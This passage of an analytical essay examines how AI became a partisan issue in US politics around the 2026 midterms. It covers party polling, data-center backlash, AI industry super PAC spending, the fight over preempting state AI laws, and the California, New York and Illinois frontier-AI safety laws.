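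These scores combine votes and statements, although statements, unlike votes, often have no consequences. Averages can also hide disagreement within a party, since one whose members all scored 3 would have the same average as one split evenly between 1 and 5.

Newsweek found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans whose defeats were known the day after the election were boosters. This is weak evidence that they lost because of their views on AI, since Newsweek does not give the share of boosters among the Republicans who won. If most House Republicans are boosters, most of those who lose will be too.

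Another count, from the summer of 2026, found a wider division. For NOTUS's *I Tried to Document How Every Member of Congress Feels About AI*, the journalist Anusha Mathur sorted 256 members into three groups by their views on AI. Nearly 70 percent of the Republicans were generally positive, while nearly 60 percent of the Democrats were generally critical. Fewer than 15 percent of either party took the opposite view.

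The two counts probably differ because NOTUS gave each member a single label for AI as a whole. A senator who wanted faster permits for AI infrastructure counted as positive about AI, so some of the division NOTUS found may be about data centers. NOTUS also left out members who had said too little to classify, whose views may be milder.

When Mathur emailed members to check her labels, Democrats replied less confidently than Republicans. Democratic staff anxiously objected to the word "critical", and she moved about a dozen Democrats out of that group. Only one Republican office asked for a change, to make clear that its boss was very positive. Democrats gain little from looking hostile to a technology that many of their constituents use, and some share Republican worries about China or want the industry's donations.

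Catastrophic risk, the subject that most concerns AI safety groups, had not become partisan at the start of 2026. *What Washington Says About AGI*, a January count that used AI models to find and score statements by members of Congress, found that few members took artificial general intelligence seriously and that ideology did not distinguish those who did. By November, *Where does Congress stand on x-risk?* (Amram, 2026) counted 42 senators in the incoming Congress who had made statements taking catastrophic risk seriously. The two counts used different methods, so the exact change is unclear, but 42 senators is far more than the few members found in January.

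Republican-leaning and Democratic-leaning states passed AI laws at about the same rate in 2025. The Consumer Federation of America counted 219 AI bills that governors signed that year. States that Donald Trump won in 2024 accounted for 62 percent of them, which matches their share of all states (31 of 50). Most of these laws were narrow, and the count does not show whether one party's laws were stricter.

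### Why some AI bills split legislators

State legislatures dealt with AI before Congress did, and their early laws suggest what makes the subject partisan. For *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026) surveyed 129 state legislators in late 2021 and early 2022 and traced four laws through debate. AI's social and ethical risks were a major concern for 76 percent of Democrats and 70 percent of Republicans. The parties disagreed about the remedy, with 67 percent of Democrats but only 38 percent of Republicans wanting formal government regulation. Only about 2 percent of invited legislators took part, so the exact figures are uncertain.

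A 2019 Idaho law shows how a sponsor can avoid a party fight. It concerned software that estimates whether a defendant is safe to release before trial. The original bill required proof that the software was free of bias, and opponents denied there was any racial bias to correct. The Republican sponsor dropped that requirement and kept a rule opening the software to public inspection. The Republican-dominated legislature then passed the bill unanimously.

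In 2021, Colorado's legislature passed a bill on discrimination by insurers' algorithms in a party-line vote, with insurance associations and civil rights groups on opposite sides. A year later it restricted facial recognition, arguably a tougher measure, with some Republican support. Six academics testified for the restrictions, and legislators discussed several concerns besides racial discrimination.

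Jacobson and colleagues conclude that AI becomes partisan when a bill ties it to something the parties already fight about. They studied only bills that passed, which probably makes cooperation look easier than it was. But their account fits data centers well, since these raise familiar disputes over climate, electricity prices and corporate tax breaks. A rule on testing AI models has no such history, though it could become partisan if it needs a large new federal agency, because the size of government is a long-standing dispute.

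### Disagreements inside each party

Trump has tied the Republican Party to the AI industry more closely than many Republicans would like. In December 2025, five months after the Senate voted almost unanimously against a ban on state AI laws, he signed an order directing his administration to sue states that regulate AI and to withhold money from them. Sanders and Schneier (2026) argue in *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge* that the order served wealthy companies at the expense of the populism that brought Trump many of his voters, and that opposition to data centers could divide his coalition.

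Republicans disagree about AI, most clearly in Florida. Governor Ron DeSantis has pressed for state rules on AI and is widely expected to run for president again. Byron Donalds, a congressman who ran to succeed him, sided with Trump and said a yearlong moratorium on data centers was unnecessary, as PBS's *How data centers became a major issue in the midterms* reports. In the Senate, Josh Hawley of Missouri has attacked AI companies more sharply than many Democrats have.

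Democrats agree that data centers are a problem but disagree about what to do. In July 2026 Governor Kathy Hochul of New York approved the first statewide moratorium on building them. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent who sits with the Democrats, wants a national one. At the time, neither of the party's leaders in Congress had endorsed a specific proposal (Mathis, 2026, *Will data center backlash decide the midterms?*). In Texas, Gina Hinojosa wanted to halt approvals, but the Democrats' winning Senate candidate, James Talarico, proposed something milder. He wanted to end data centers' sales tax exemption, the cost of which is approaching a projected $3.3 billion (Ruddock, 2026, *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*).

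### What voters of each party think

Voters in both parties are uneasy about AI. An AP-NORC poll published in October 2026 found that 64 percent of adults, including majorities of both Democrats and Republicans, thought AI was developing too fast. About eight in ten wanted the government to make it a priority to protect workers and keep AI under human control (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*).

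The size of the party difference depends on the question.

| Poll | Democrats | Independents | Republicans | Gap between the parties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI is moving too fast (YouGov, mid-May 2026) | 77% | 69% | 68% | 9 points |
| AI is moving too fast (YouGov, around June 1, 2026) | 71% | 59% | 66% | 5 points |
| Opposes a local data center (UMass, August 2026) | 76% | 67% | 52% | 24 points |
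| Opposes a local data center (CBS exit poll, November 2026) | 87% | 78% | 62% | 25 points |

The first two rows come from YouGov's *Most Americans say artificial intelligence (AI) development moving too fast* (2026) and *More expect artificial intelligence (AI) to affect economy negatively than positively* (2026). The UMass survey's researchers published its results in Talking Points Memo, and Lundry gives the CBS figures.

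Voters differ most on data centers, the same topic that divides Congress most. Carmines and Stimson would expect this, but politicians may not be the cause. In the UMass survey, 28 percent of respondents cited environmental harm to explain their opposition to local data centers, and the parties' voters had been far apart on the environment for years. Some of the 24-point gap may therefore come from the older division over climate. The gap was also only one point wider in November than in August, despite months of campaigning, although the two surveys used different samples.

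Local votes showed even less division. Nathaniel Persily, the Stanford law professor, saw only a small party difference in them. In Morgan County, a rural Illinois county that usually votes Republican, 88 percent of voters sided with restrictions. In Alhambra, a mostly Democratic city near Los Angeles, 83 percent did in early counts. People who would answer a pollster differently may still vote the same way on an actual building.

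The change over time looks more like the beginning of sorting. Since 2021, Pew has asked Americans whether AI's growing use in daily life makes them more concerned than excited. Republicans were more worried at first, but their concern fell from 59 percent in 2023 to 50 percent in 2025. Concern among Democrats rose from 31 percent in 2021 to 46 percent in 2023 and 51 percent in 2025 (Anderson and Bishop 2025, *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*). Since then, the parties have been level or, on a different question asked by YouGov, Democrats have been slightly more worried. The parties also changed places on race in the 1960s before they moved far apart.

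Part of that change may reflect who is president. In Pew's March 2025 survey, two months after Trump returned to office, 54 percent of Republicans but 36 percent of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively. That gap could reverse under a Democratic president even if views of AI stayed the same.

Republican voters have not turned against AI regulation. In Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026), Republicans were less supportive of AI rules than Democrats, but more of them favored rules than opposed them, even at the risk of losing America's lead over China. The Institute for Family Studies' *Trump Voters in Red States Oppose AI Accelerationism* reports similar views. The institute campaigns for tighter rules, but it is conservative and has no reason to help Democrats.

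Opinions of technology companies may be dividing by party sooner than opinions of AI itself. The Washington Times (2026) reports that in a May 2026 Harris poll, Nvidia, Meta and several other technology companies had better reputations among Republicans than among Democrats, and the gap was growing. Anthropic, which had clashed publicly with the Trump administration, had a gap of only one point.

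### Can party cues change minds about AI?

A party cue is information about which side a party or its leader supports. Experiments on topics other than AI have found that cues can strongly influence opinion. Michael Barber and Jeremy Pope told some Americans that Trump supported a liberal policy and told others that he supported the conservative alternative, and many Republicans moved toward whichever position they were told he held. Ma and Miles (2025) varied the parties' positions on an imaginary trade agreement. Support for the agreement fell when people learned that their own party opposed it or that the other party favored it.

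There is little experimental evidence of this kind on AI. *Artificial Intelligence and Political Polarization*, a registered trial that ran from August to November 2026, asked people to reflect on different parts of their identity, such as their economic position, and then divide $100 among four organizations. It has no reported results and did not test party cues. Trade is a reasonable comparison for technical AI rules, since most people know little about either and might rely on a party they trust.

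Trump's defense of data centers was a rough real-world test of whether a party leader can change voters' opinions. In August 2026 he wrote that communities should refuse them only if they wanted to be "backwards and poor". Most Republican voters still opposed a local data center in November, though opposition might have been higher without his support. People can judge noise and electricity bills for themselves, which probably makes their opinions of data centers harder to change. Opinions about safety tests for AI models could divide much faster if party leaders took opposite sides.

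### Plans for 2028

Most voters had no preferred party on AI in spring 2026. In an NBC News poll, 20 percent said Republicans would handle it better, 19 percent said Democrats, 33 percent said neither, and 24 percent said the parties were about the same (Particle.news, *NBC Poll*). In a September AP-NORC poll, few people thought either party had an advantage on AI, although 67 percent disapproved of Trump's handling of it (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*).

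Democrats think they have since taken the lead. A September YouGov poll found that likely voters trusted them more than Republicans to respond to AI. *Dems to test AI backlash in key House races* (Curi, 2026) reports that voters in four competitive House districts trusted Democrats over Republicans by 7 to 10 points to hold AI executives accountable. A Democratic group, Tomorrow Together, paid for the district polls, and the question about holding executives accountable favors Democrats. A modest lead is plausible, but it is too recent to count as issue ownership.

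Possible presidential candidates are already competing to claim the issue. *Democrats audition the AI backlash for 2028* (Mills and Curi, 2026) reports that mentions of technology on X by 21 Democrats whom commentators have named as contenders nearly quadrupled between January and mid-October 2026. Technology became the second most common topic in their press releases, after jobs and the economy. The figures come from a study for Reset Tech, which campaigns for regulation, and also cover subjects such as school phone bans.

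After the midterms, Tomorrow Together announced $1.1 million for research on how Democrats should talk about AI. At a party conference in Denver that November, the data analyst David Shor called AI a rare issue on which voters of both parties want regulation, as ABC News' *Democratic political group launches new push to shape AI agenda* (2026) reports. The plan could reduce the Republican support that made the issue attractive. If it makes regulation a Democratic cause, Republican voters may react against it, as they apparently did against Democratic messages on climate.

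### Three possible paths

The division could develop in three ways, each with signs that anyone can check by the end of the 2028 election.

| Path | What politicians would do | What polls would show |
|---|---|---|
| One party owns AI regulation | Nearly all Democrats and almost no Republicans vote for the main AI bills | Democrats lead by more than 10 points on AI in independent polls, and Republican concern falls |
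| Both parties compete for it | Leading Republican presidential candidates promise tougher rules than Trump's, and major bills attract votes from both parties | Neither party has a clear lead, and concern stays high in both |
| Each party adopts a different grievance | Democrats emphasize electricity bills and corporate power, while Republicans emphasize family life and China | Voters agree that AI is moving too fast but increasingly disagree about the main danger |

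Data centers are the AI issue that Democrats in Congress come closest to owning. Democratic campaigns and their allies spent $140 million on advertising against data centers in 2026, according to Newsweek, while Trump defended the projects. But Axios' *Data center uproar scrambles the midterm election* (2026) describes candidates in both parties hurrying to distance themselves from data centers before the election, and Republican voters give their politicians good reason to keep doing so.

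Both parties can still compete over the wider subject of AI. In September, Democratic strategists warned in Winsor (2026), *‘Smart Republicans Are Terrified’*, that Hawley could outflank their party. Trump cannot run again, so his successor will be free to drop his position. The Republican primary will be the best test, because candidates who want to regulate AI will have to defend that view before the party's most committed voters. If one of them wins, the parties will be much less likely to divide over AI as they did over climate.

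The evidence that the parties have different grievances about AI is weaker, because they share several. Members of both want to protect children from chatbots, and the House voted 409 to 2 for the Take It Down Act, which covers AI-generated sexual images made without the subject's consent. But parties that share a grievance do not always agree on a law to address it. Politicians of both parties have criticized social media companies for years, yet Democrats have generally wanted the companies to remove more harmful content, while many Republicans have accused them of censorship.

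Germany provides a partial comparison. *What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?* (2025), a study of AI that moderates online content, describes the subject as less politicized there than in the United States. Its hypothesis was that supporters of the German Greens would favor AI moderation for every purpose tested, because the party has pushed for strong rules against misinformation and hate speech. In a system with several parties, a small party can become closely identified with an issue without giving half the electorate a reason to oppose it. The European Parliament also passed the EU's AI Act, which applies in Germany, by 523 votes to 46 in 2024, with support from both the center-right and the center-left.

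Campaigners would probably benefit most if the parties competed over AI, since a law that both had voted for would be more likely to survive a change of government. If AI became a Democratic issue, the resulting laws could be stronger, but they would pass only while Democrats held power, and a Republican successor would have a reason to repeal them.

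## How votes and industry money have shaped AI law

Companies can influence a law without changing what voters think, as long as legislators fear their campaign spending. The AI companies and investors who spent on the 2026 elections copied this approach from the cryptocurrency industry, which had used it two years earlier with apparent success.

### The cryptocurrency model

Fairshake is a super PAC that gets most of its money from the crypto companies Coinbase and Ripple and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. With two affiliates, it spent more than $130 million on the 2024 congressional elections. It supported friendly candidates in both parties and attacked a few prominent critics. GZERO Media credits Fairshake with helping to elect more than 50 candidates.

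In California's Senate primary, Fairshake spent about $10 million against Katie Porter, a Democrat, on ads that accused her of taking corporate money and did not mention crypto. It then spent about $40 million against Sherrod Brown of Ohio, who chaired the Senate Banking Committee. When Brown lost, the group announced that "thanks to our efforts, he will be leaving the Senate" (White, 2026, *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*). But Brown lost by less than four points while Donald Trump won Ohio by eleven, so the presidential race could explain the defeat by itself. White adds that Fairshake raises its success rate by giving small sums to candidates who are certain to win.

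In July 2025 Trump signed the GENIUS Act, the first federal law on stablecoins, digital tokens meant to hold a fixed value, usually one dollar. It requires issuers to keep a dollar in cash, short-term government debt or similar assets for every dollar of tokens. The industry wanted the law because it made stablecoins a recognized financial product. The Senate passed it 68 to 30, with 18 Democrats in favor.

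Fairshake could plausibly have influenced those Democrats. The bill needed 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, Republicans held only 53 seats, and Fairshake had already collected more than $100 million for the next election. But 71 House Democrats had voted for a broader crypto bill in May 2024, before most of the group's spending, and Trump had campaigned as a friend of the industry. Fairshake also backs candidates who already agree with it, so their later votes do not show that its money changed their minds. It probably made Democratic votes easier to win, but a Republican government would have wanted the law anyway.

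### How ads about other subjects can influence a vote

Few voters have an opinion about stablecoins, so an industry group that opposes a candidate over them runs attack ads on whatever subject will do the most damage. Viewers may never learn why the group paid for the ads, but other politicians know. Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, says the spending is partly a signal to those politicians, as Rogelberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*.

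Suppose, using invented numbers, that a legislator expects to gain 0.1 percentage points at the next election by supporting strict rules on crypto, because few voters care about the issue. She sees a one-in-ten chance that the industry will respond with ads that reduce her vote share by 3 points, an expected loss of 0.3 points. She is better off voting with the industry, which may never have to spend anything against her. If supporting strict rules would gain her a full point, she would be better off doing so despite the threat.

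AI groups have followed the method closely. According to *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* (Jenkins, 2026), a watchdog had collected more than 175 of their ads by August 2026, and most did not discuss AI. In the Illinois primaries that March, ads from AI and crypto groups mostly promised to fight Trump and support liberal policies. The groups' involvement still became controversial, according to Fortune (2026). Fairshake spent more than $10 million against Juliana Stratton, who won the Democratic Senate nomination and then the seat.

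Paul Jorgensen, who studies campaign finance, told The Texas Tribune (2026) that AI spending would certainly affect how members of Congress vote. He may be right, but the effect is hard to observe because a legislator who fears that spending may never introduce a bill, which leaves no vote to study.

### The rival AI networks

Three sets of groups spent heavily on the 2026 federal elections. The table draws on *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026), a guide from the Higher Ground Institute.

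| Groups | Main backers | Aim |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz; Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and Anna Brockman | Light regulation and one federal law that overrides state laws |
| Public First | Anthropic, its chief executive Dario Amodei and some of its researchers | Binding safety rules for the most advanced AI, with support from both parties |
| Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together | Technology workers, teachers' unions and Democratic donors | Making AI money a political liability |

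Leading the Future and Public First each have one super PAC for Democrats and another for Republicans. Public First also has a nonprofit, Public First Action, which has received $40 million from Anthropic. Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Anthropic barred the nonprofit from spending that money on elections. But the nonprofit has other donors, and it gave nearly $10 million to its Democratic super PAC in the second quarter of 2026, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms*.

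By November 6, Leading the Future and its allies had spent $27.9 million on federal races, while the safety and populist groups, which support regulation, had spent $44.4 million. The gap was partly due to Leading the Future holding money back. It had raised about $140 million by August and finished the election with more than $20 million unspent. It also routed more than $30 million through new Delaware corporations, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), and a watchdog has accused it of breaking disclosure rules.

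Jenkins cites a New York Times report that super PACs funded by Meta were ready to spend $65 million on state candidates.

Much of Public First's money came from an AI company, so it does not prove that the public wants safety rules. Leading the Future's backers argue that regulation protects large, established companies from new competitors. Amodei says he supports regulation because advanced AI is dangerous. Both claims could be true. Neither network is a movement under the definition that Amenta and colleagues use.

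### The fight over Alex Bores

Alex Bores, a member of New York's state assembly, co-wrote the RAISE Act, a safety law for the most advanced AI models. In 2026 he ran in the Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district, a safe Democratic seat in Manhattan. Leading the Future made him its first target in November 2025, when he was far from the favorite.

The network spent more than $8 million against Bores. Some of its ads attacked him for having worked at Palantir, a software company that works for the immigration authorities, even though Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale was a donor to Leading the Future. Groups that favored AI safety spent about $19 million to support Bores, including $13 million from Public First's Democratic super PAC. Most of the rest came from allied groups, including one backed by Ripple co-founder Chris Larsen.

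Bores lost the June 23 primary to Micah Lasher, another member of the assembly, who won 39 percent of the vote. Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supported a moratorium on data centers. In his victory speech he told the AI companies, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you."

Leading the Future opposed a prominent critic who lost his race for Congress, but the winner, Lasher, wanted much the same laws. Public First spent more than Leading the Future but could not claim to have elected a champion of AI safety. Neither side's money clearly decided the race, since Lasher was already expected to win and had $10 million in support from former mayor Michael Bloomberg.

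The attacks may have helped Bores. Nathan Calvin of Encode told Axios (*AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*) that Bores was polling in single digits before Leading the Future intervened, and that he lost by only a few thousand votes. Weigel (2025) had already noted in November 2025 that the attacks were helping him, in *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*. But the $19 million spent in his favor could explain much of his later rise. Manhattan Democrats are also unusually likely to admire someone whom Trump-supporting investors dislike.

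Piper (2026) argues in *The spectacular failure of the first AI Super PAC* that the crypto method does not work for AI. Bores says this is because AI affects nearly everyone, while crypto does not. Yet in a Blue Rose Research survey of more than 6,000 people, described by Rogelberg, AI ranked only 29th of 39 issues in importance to voters. The industry's threats may still work on technical questions that few voters follow, such as how companies must test their models. They are less likely to work on data centers or jobs, where candidates can use the industry's attacks to advertise their independence.

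### The November results

After the New York primary, the AI networks became more cautious. Sledge found in late October that only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Leading the Future put most of its general-election money into safe seats. In competitive races, it spent the most to support Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that her opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won despite the network's $4.8 million in spending.

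The other two Republicans that Leading the Future backed in competitive races, in Montana and North Carolina, also lost. The populist groups' apparently much stronger record may largely reflect the national swing to Democrats, who gained more than 40 House seats and won control of both chambers. All six of Tomorrow Together's targets and all five of Guardrails Alliance's lost, ten people in total because both groups targeted Senator Jon Husted of Ohio. Nine of the ten were Republicans. The national swing cannot explain the defeat of the tenth, Jimmy Gomez, a Democratic congressman from Los Angeles.

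Public First's results make the problem clearer because it supported candidates in both parties. The table counts the general-election candidates Gage names, but leaves out Leading the Future's safe seats.

| Network | Its Democrats who won | Its Republicans who won |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | 1 of 1 | 0 of 3 |
| Public First | 4 of 4 | 1 of 5 |

A candidate's party predicted the result far better than which AI network paid for the ads. In Florida's 25th district, one network, Leading the Future, supported the Democrat, Jared Moskowitz, and the other, Public First, supported the Republican, Scott Singer. Moskowitz won, but so did most Democrats in close races.

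Other wealthy donors also did badly. *"This might just be the biggest defeat for big money in politics"* (Gioino, 2026) describes losses for Elon Musk's candidate in Texas and for two billionaires who ran for office themselves. Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which White rated them clear or likely favorites, but only 10 of 18 competitive races. About half of Fairshake's $154.5 million supported losing candidates. The crypto industry spent $64 million to keep Brown out of the Senate, but he won.

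The ads may still have had an effect despite these defeats, since Brown might have won by more without them. Comparing similar districts with and without heavy spending could also mislead, because the networks choose where to spend. If a group funds candidates because they are struggling, its spending will seem to cause their defeats.

The losses could still change how legislators behave, because the method depends on legislators being afraid. White thinks Fairshake's influence in Congress has greatly diminished, and in October Sam Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working. But Leading the Future says it will return for 2028, and a legislator in a close seat may not want to risk its opposition.

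### Who stopped the ban on state AI laws?

Leading the Future wants Congress to override state AI laws, a step known as preemption. In May 2025, before Leading the Future existed, the House passed a Republican budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas rewrote the ban so that states would risk losing federal broadband money if they regulated AI. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision from the bill.

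That margin exaggerates the opposition. Two days earlier, Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee had agreed with Cruz on a five-year version of the ban, with exceptions for child safety and for artists' voices and likenesses. She then abandoned the deal and proposed removing the ban. Once the ban was clearly going to fail, its supporters had little reason to defend it, and even Cruz voted for Blackburn's amendment.

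State officials probably deserve the most credit for defeating the ban. Forty attorneys general from both parties wrote to Congress against it in May, and 17 Republican governors did the same a few days before the vote. The timing fits, and these officials could reach key senators directly. Republican leaders needed almost every vote in their party for the budget bill, which passed later that day only because Vice President JD Vance broke a tie. They could not risk the bill over a measure their own governors opposed.

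Organized advocates helped by giving Blackburn reasons to withdraw from the deal. Child-safety groups said its exceptions were too weak, musicians wanted to keep Tennessee's law against AI imitations of their voices, and Steve Bannon attacked the ban from the right. AI safety groups also opposed it but had less influence with conservative senators.

Public pressure is harder to credit with the outcome. Polls found that most Americans opposed the ban after hearing it described, but there were no large protests, and few voters could have followed an amendment that changed several times in a week. Senators may have feared how voters would react later, especially if a child was harmed in a state that Congress had stopped from acting.

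The ban failed even though companies mostly lobbied for it. Amodei, however, had publicly opposed it. Large technology companies spent $50 million on federal lobbying in the first nine months of 2025, according to Quartz, but that sum covers every subject they lobbied on.

By November, Republican leaders were looking for another way to pass a ban, as Quinlan (2025) describes in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*. They considered adding it to the annual defense bill but again gave up after objections from both parties.

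### Trump's order against state laws

Trump signed his order against state AI laws on December 11, 2025, within days of that second failure. In it, he threatened states with lawsuits and the loss of broadband money, and told the Commerce Department to list the state laws it considered too burdensome. He also asked officials to draft a federal law that would override state AI laws but leave the states' child-safety rules in place.

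The public had no obvious part in the order, which went against what most voters said they wanted. Technology investors had pressed for it, and David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then Trump's AI adviser, championed it inside the White House. The governors and attorneys general who had helped to stop Congress could not block the order, because Trump could issue it without anyone else's vote. At most, earlier protests about child safety may explain why the order exempts child safety laws.

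But an executive order cannot repeal a state law. A court must find that the state law conflicts with the Constitution or a federal law, or Congress must override it. The privacy group EPIC has made this argument against every federal attempt to preempt state AI laws since the order, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

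The order could still discourage states from passing new laws. In early 2026 the White House pressed Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, to drop a bill on AI transparency. Fiefia then campaigned against technology money and won his race for the state senate. His win suggests that at least one Republican could defy the administration on AI and still be elected, though legislators who gave in would have attracted less notice.

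Supporters of preemption have since offered more in return. In June 2026 the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan released a draft House bill that would override certain state laws for three years and create federal rules, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports. A safety group said it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, and a leading House Democrat soon undercut it. But the proposed ban had shrunk from ten years to three and now came with regulation, so the earlier defeats had probably forced supporters to concede more to get a deal.

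### Three state laws on advanced AI

California, New York and Illinois have passed the main American laws on frontier AI, meaning the most advanced models. Each law requires large developers to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents.

California's law, SB 53, followed Governor Newsom's 2024 veto of SB 1047. The earlier bill would have let the state sue developers whose models caused severe harm and would have required independent audits. It polled well, and more than 100 actors and other entertainers signed a letter supporting it. After the veto, Newsom asked a group of academics, including the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, to recommend a different approach. Their June 2025 report emphasized transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. Senator Scott Wiener, who had written SB 1047, rewrote SB 53 to match, and Newsom signed it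 that September.

Voters supported regulation both when SB 1047 failed and when SB 53 passed, so the bills' content, rather than public opinion, explains the different outcomes. Expert advocates kept pressing for regulation and helped write both bills, while Newsom's advisers gave him a version he could accept. SB 53 was milder partly because companies had objected to SB 1047. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 shortly before the final votes, which made it harder for other companies to argue that no developer could comply.

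New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act by large majorities in June 2025. Bores and his co-sponsor, Senator Andrew Gounardes, worked with AI safety experts on the bill. It would have prohibited developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of serious harm. After months of industry lobbying, Governor Kathy Hochul agreed to sign it only if legislators accepted changes that brought it closer to California's law. The changes removed the prohibition and cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million.

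Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, about a week after Trump's order and a month after Leading the Future named Bores as a target. Neither threat stopped the law, but ordinary lobbying had already removed its strictest rule, at far less cost than the campaign against Bores.

Illinois went further in one respect. SB 315, which its governor signed in July 2026, is the first law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. Public pressure is a more plausible cause here, because anger about AI had grown much stronger by then. But safety experts had long proposed outside audits, and SB 1047 had included them. California and New York had also shown that companies could tolerate frontier AI laws. Crediting voters with the Illinois law would require evidence that they caused legislators to change the bill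 or how they voted on it.

None of the three laws limits how powerful a model a company may build. All three passed without a mass movement, which gives some support to Leicht's view that small groups of experts can win safety laws. But governors in California and New York removed the rules that companies disliked most, which suggests that there are limits to what experts can win without public pressure.

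### What the new Congress could change

Democrats will control both the House and the Senate from January 2027. They plan to introduce many bills on AI and data centers, according to Claims Journal's *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026). The outgoing Republican Congress mostly promoted AI and declined to restrict it. Democrats were still preparing their agenda in early December, when the Associated Press published *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026).

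Trump can veto any of these bills. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of the votes in each chamber (290 in the House and 67 in the Senate if everyone votes), and Democrats are far short of both. Most bills will also need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster. A national moratorium on data centers, or a law that cancels Trump's order against the states, therefore has little chance before 2029 unless many Republicans support it.

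Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) describes a split between Democrats who want to compromise with Republicans and those who want sweeping rules. A compromise would probably have to include some preemption, which is what the industry wants most and what many state officials have resisted for two years.

Franzen (2026) explains in *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* that even if Trump vetoes its bills, the new majority can investigate the administration, bargain over spending and block nominees. Committees could question AI executives under oath and demand documents about how the White House has dealt with their companies.

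One likely subject of legislation is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary safety commitments that AI companies signed in September 2026. Franzen cites a report that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, started the discussions and circulated language that became the agreement. On December 3 the White House said that six companies would form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, according to Reuters. Congress could try to turn such promises into law, and Trump would find it awkward to veto a bill based on his own accord.

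Democrats have the most power over preemption because they can block it by doing nothing. If Congress doesn't override the states, the California, New York and Illinois laws stand unless a court strikes them down. Leading the Future would need Democratic votes to pass preemption, and it has just spent most of its money in competitive general-election races on Republicans who lost.
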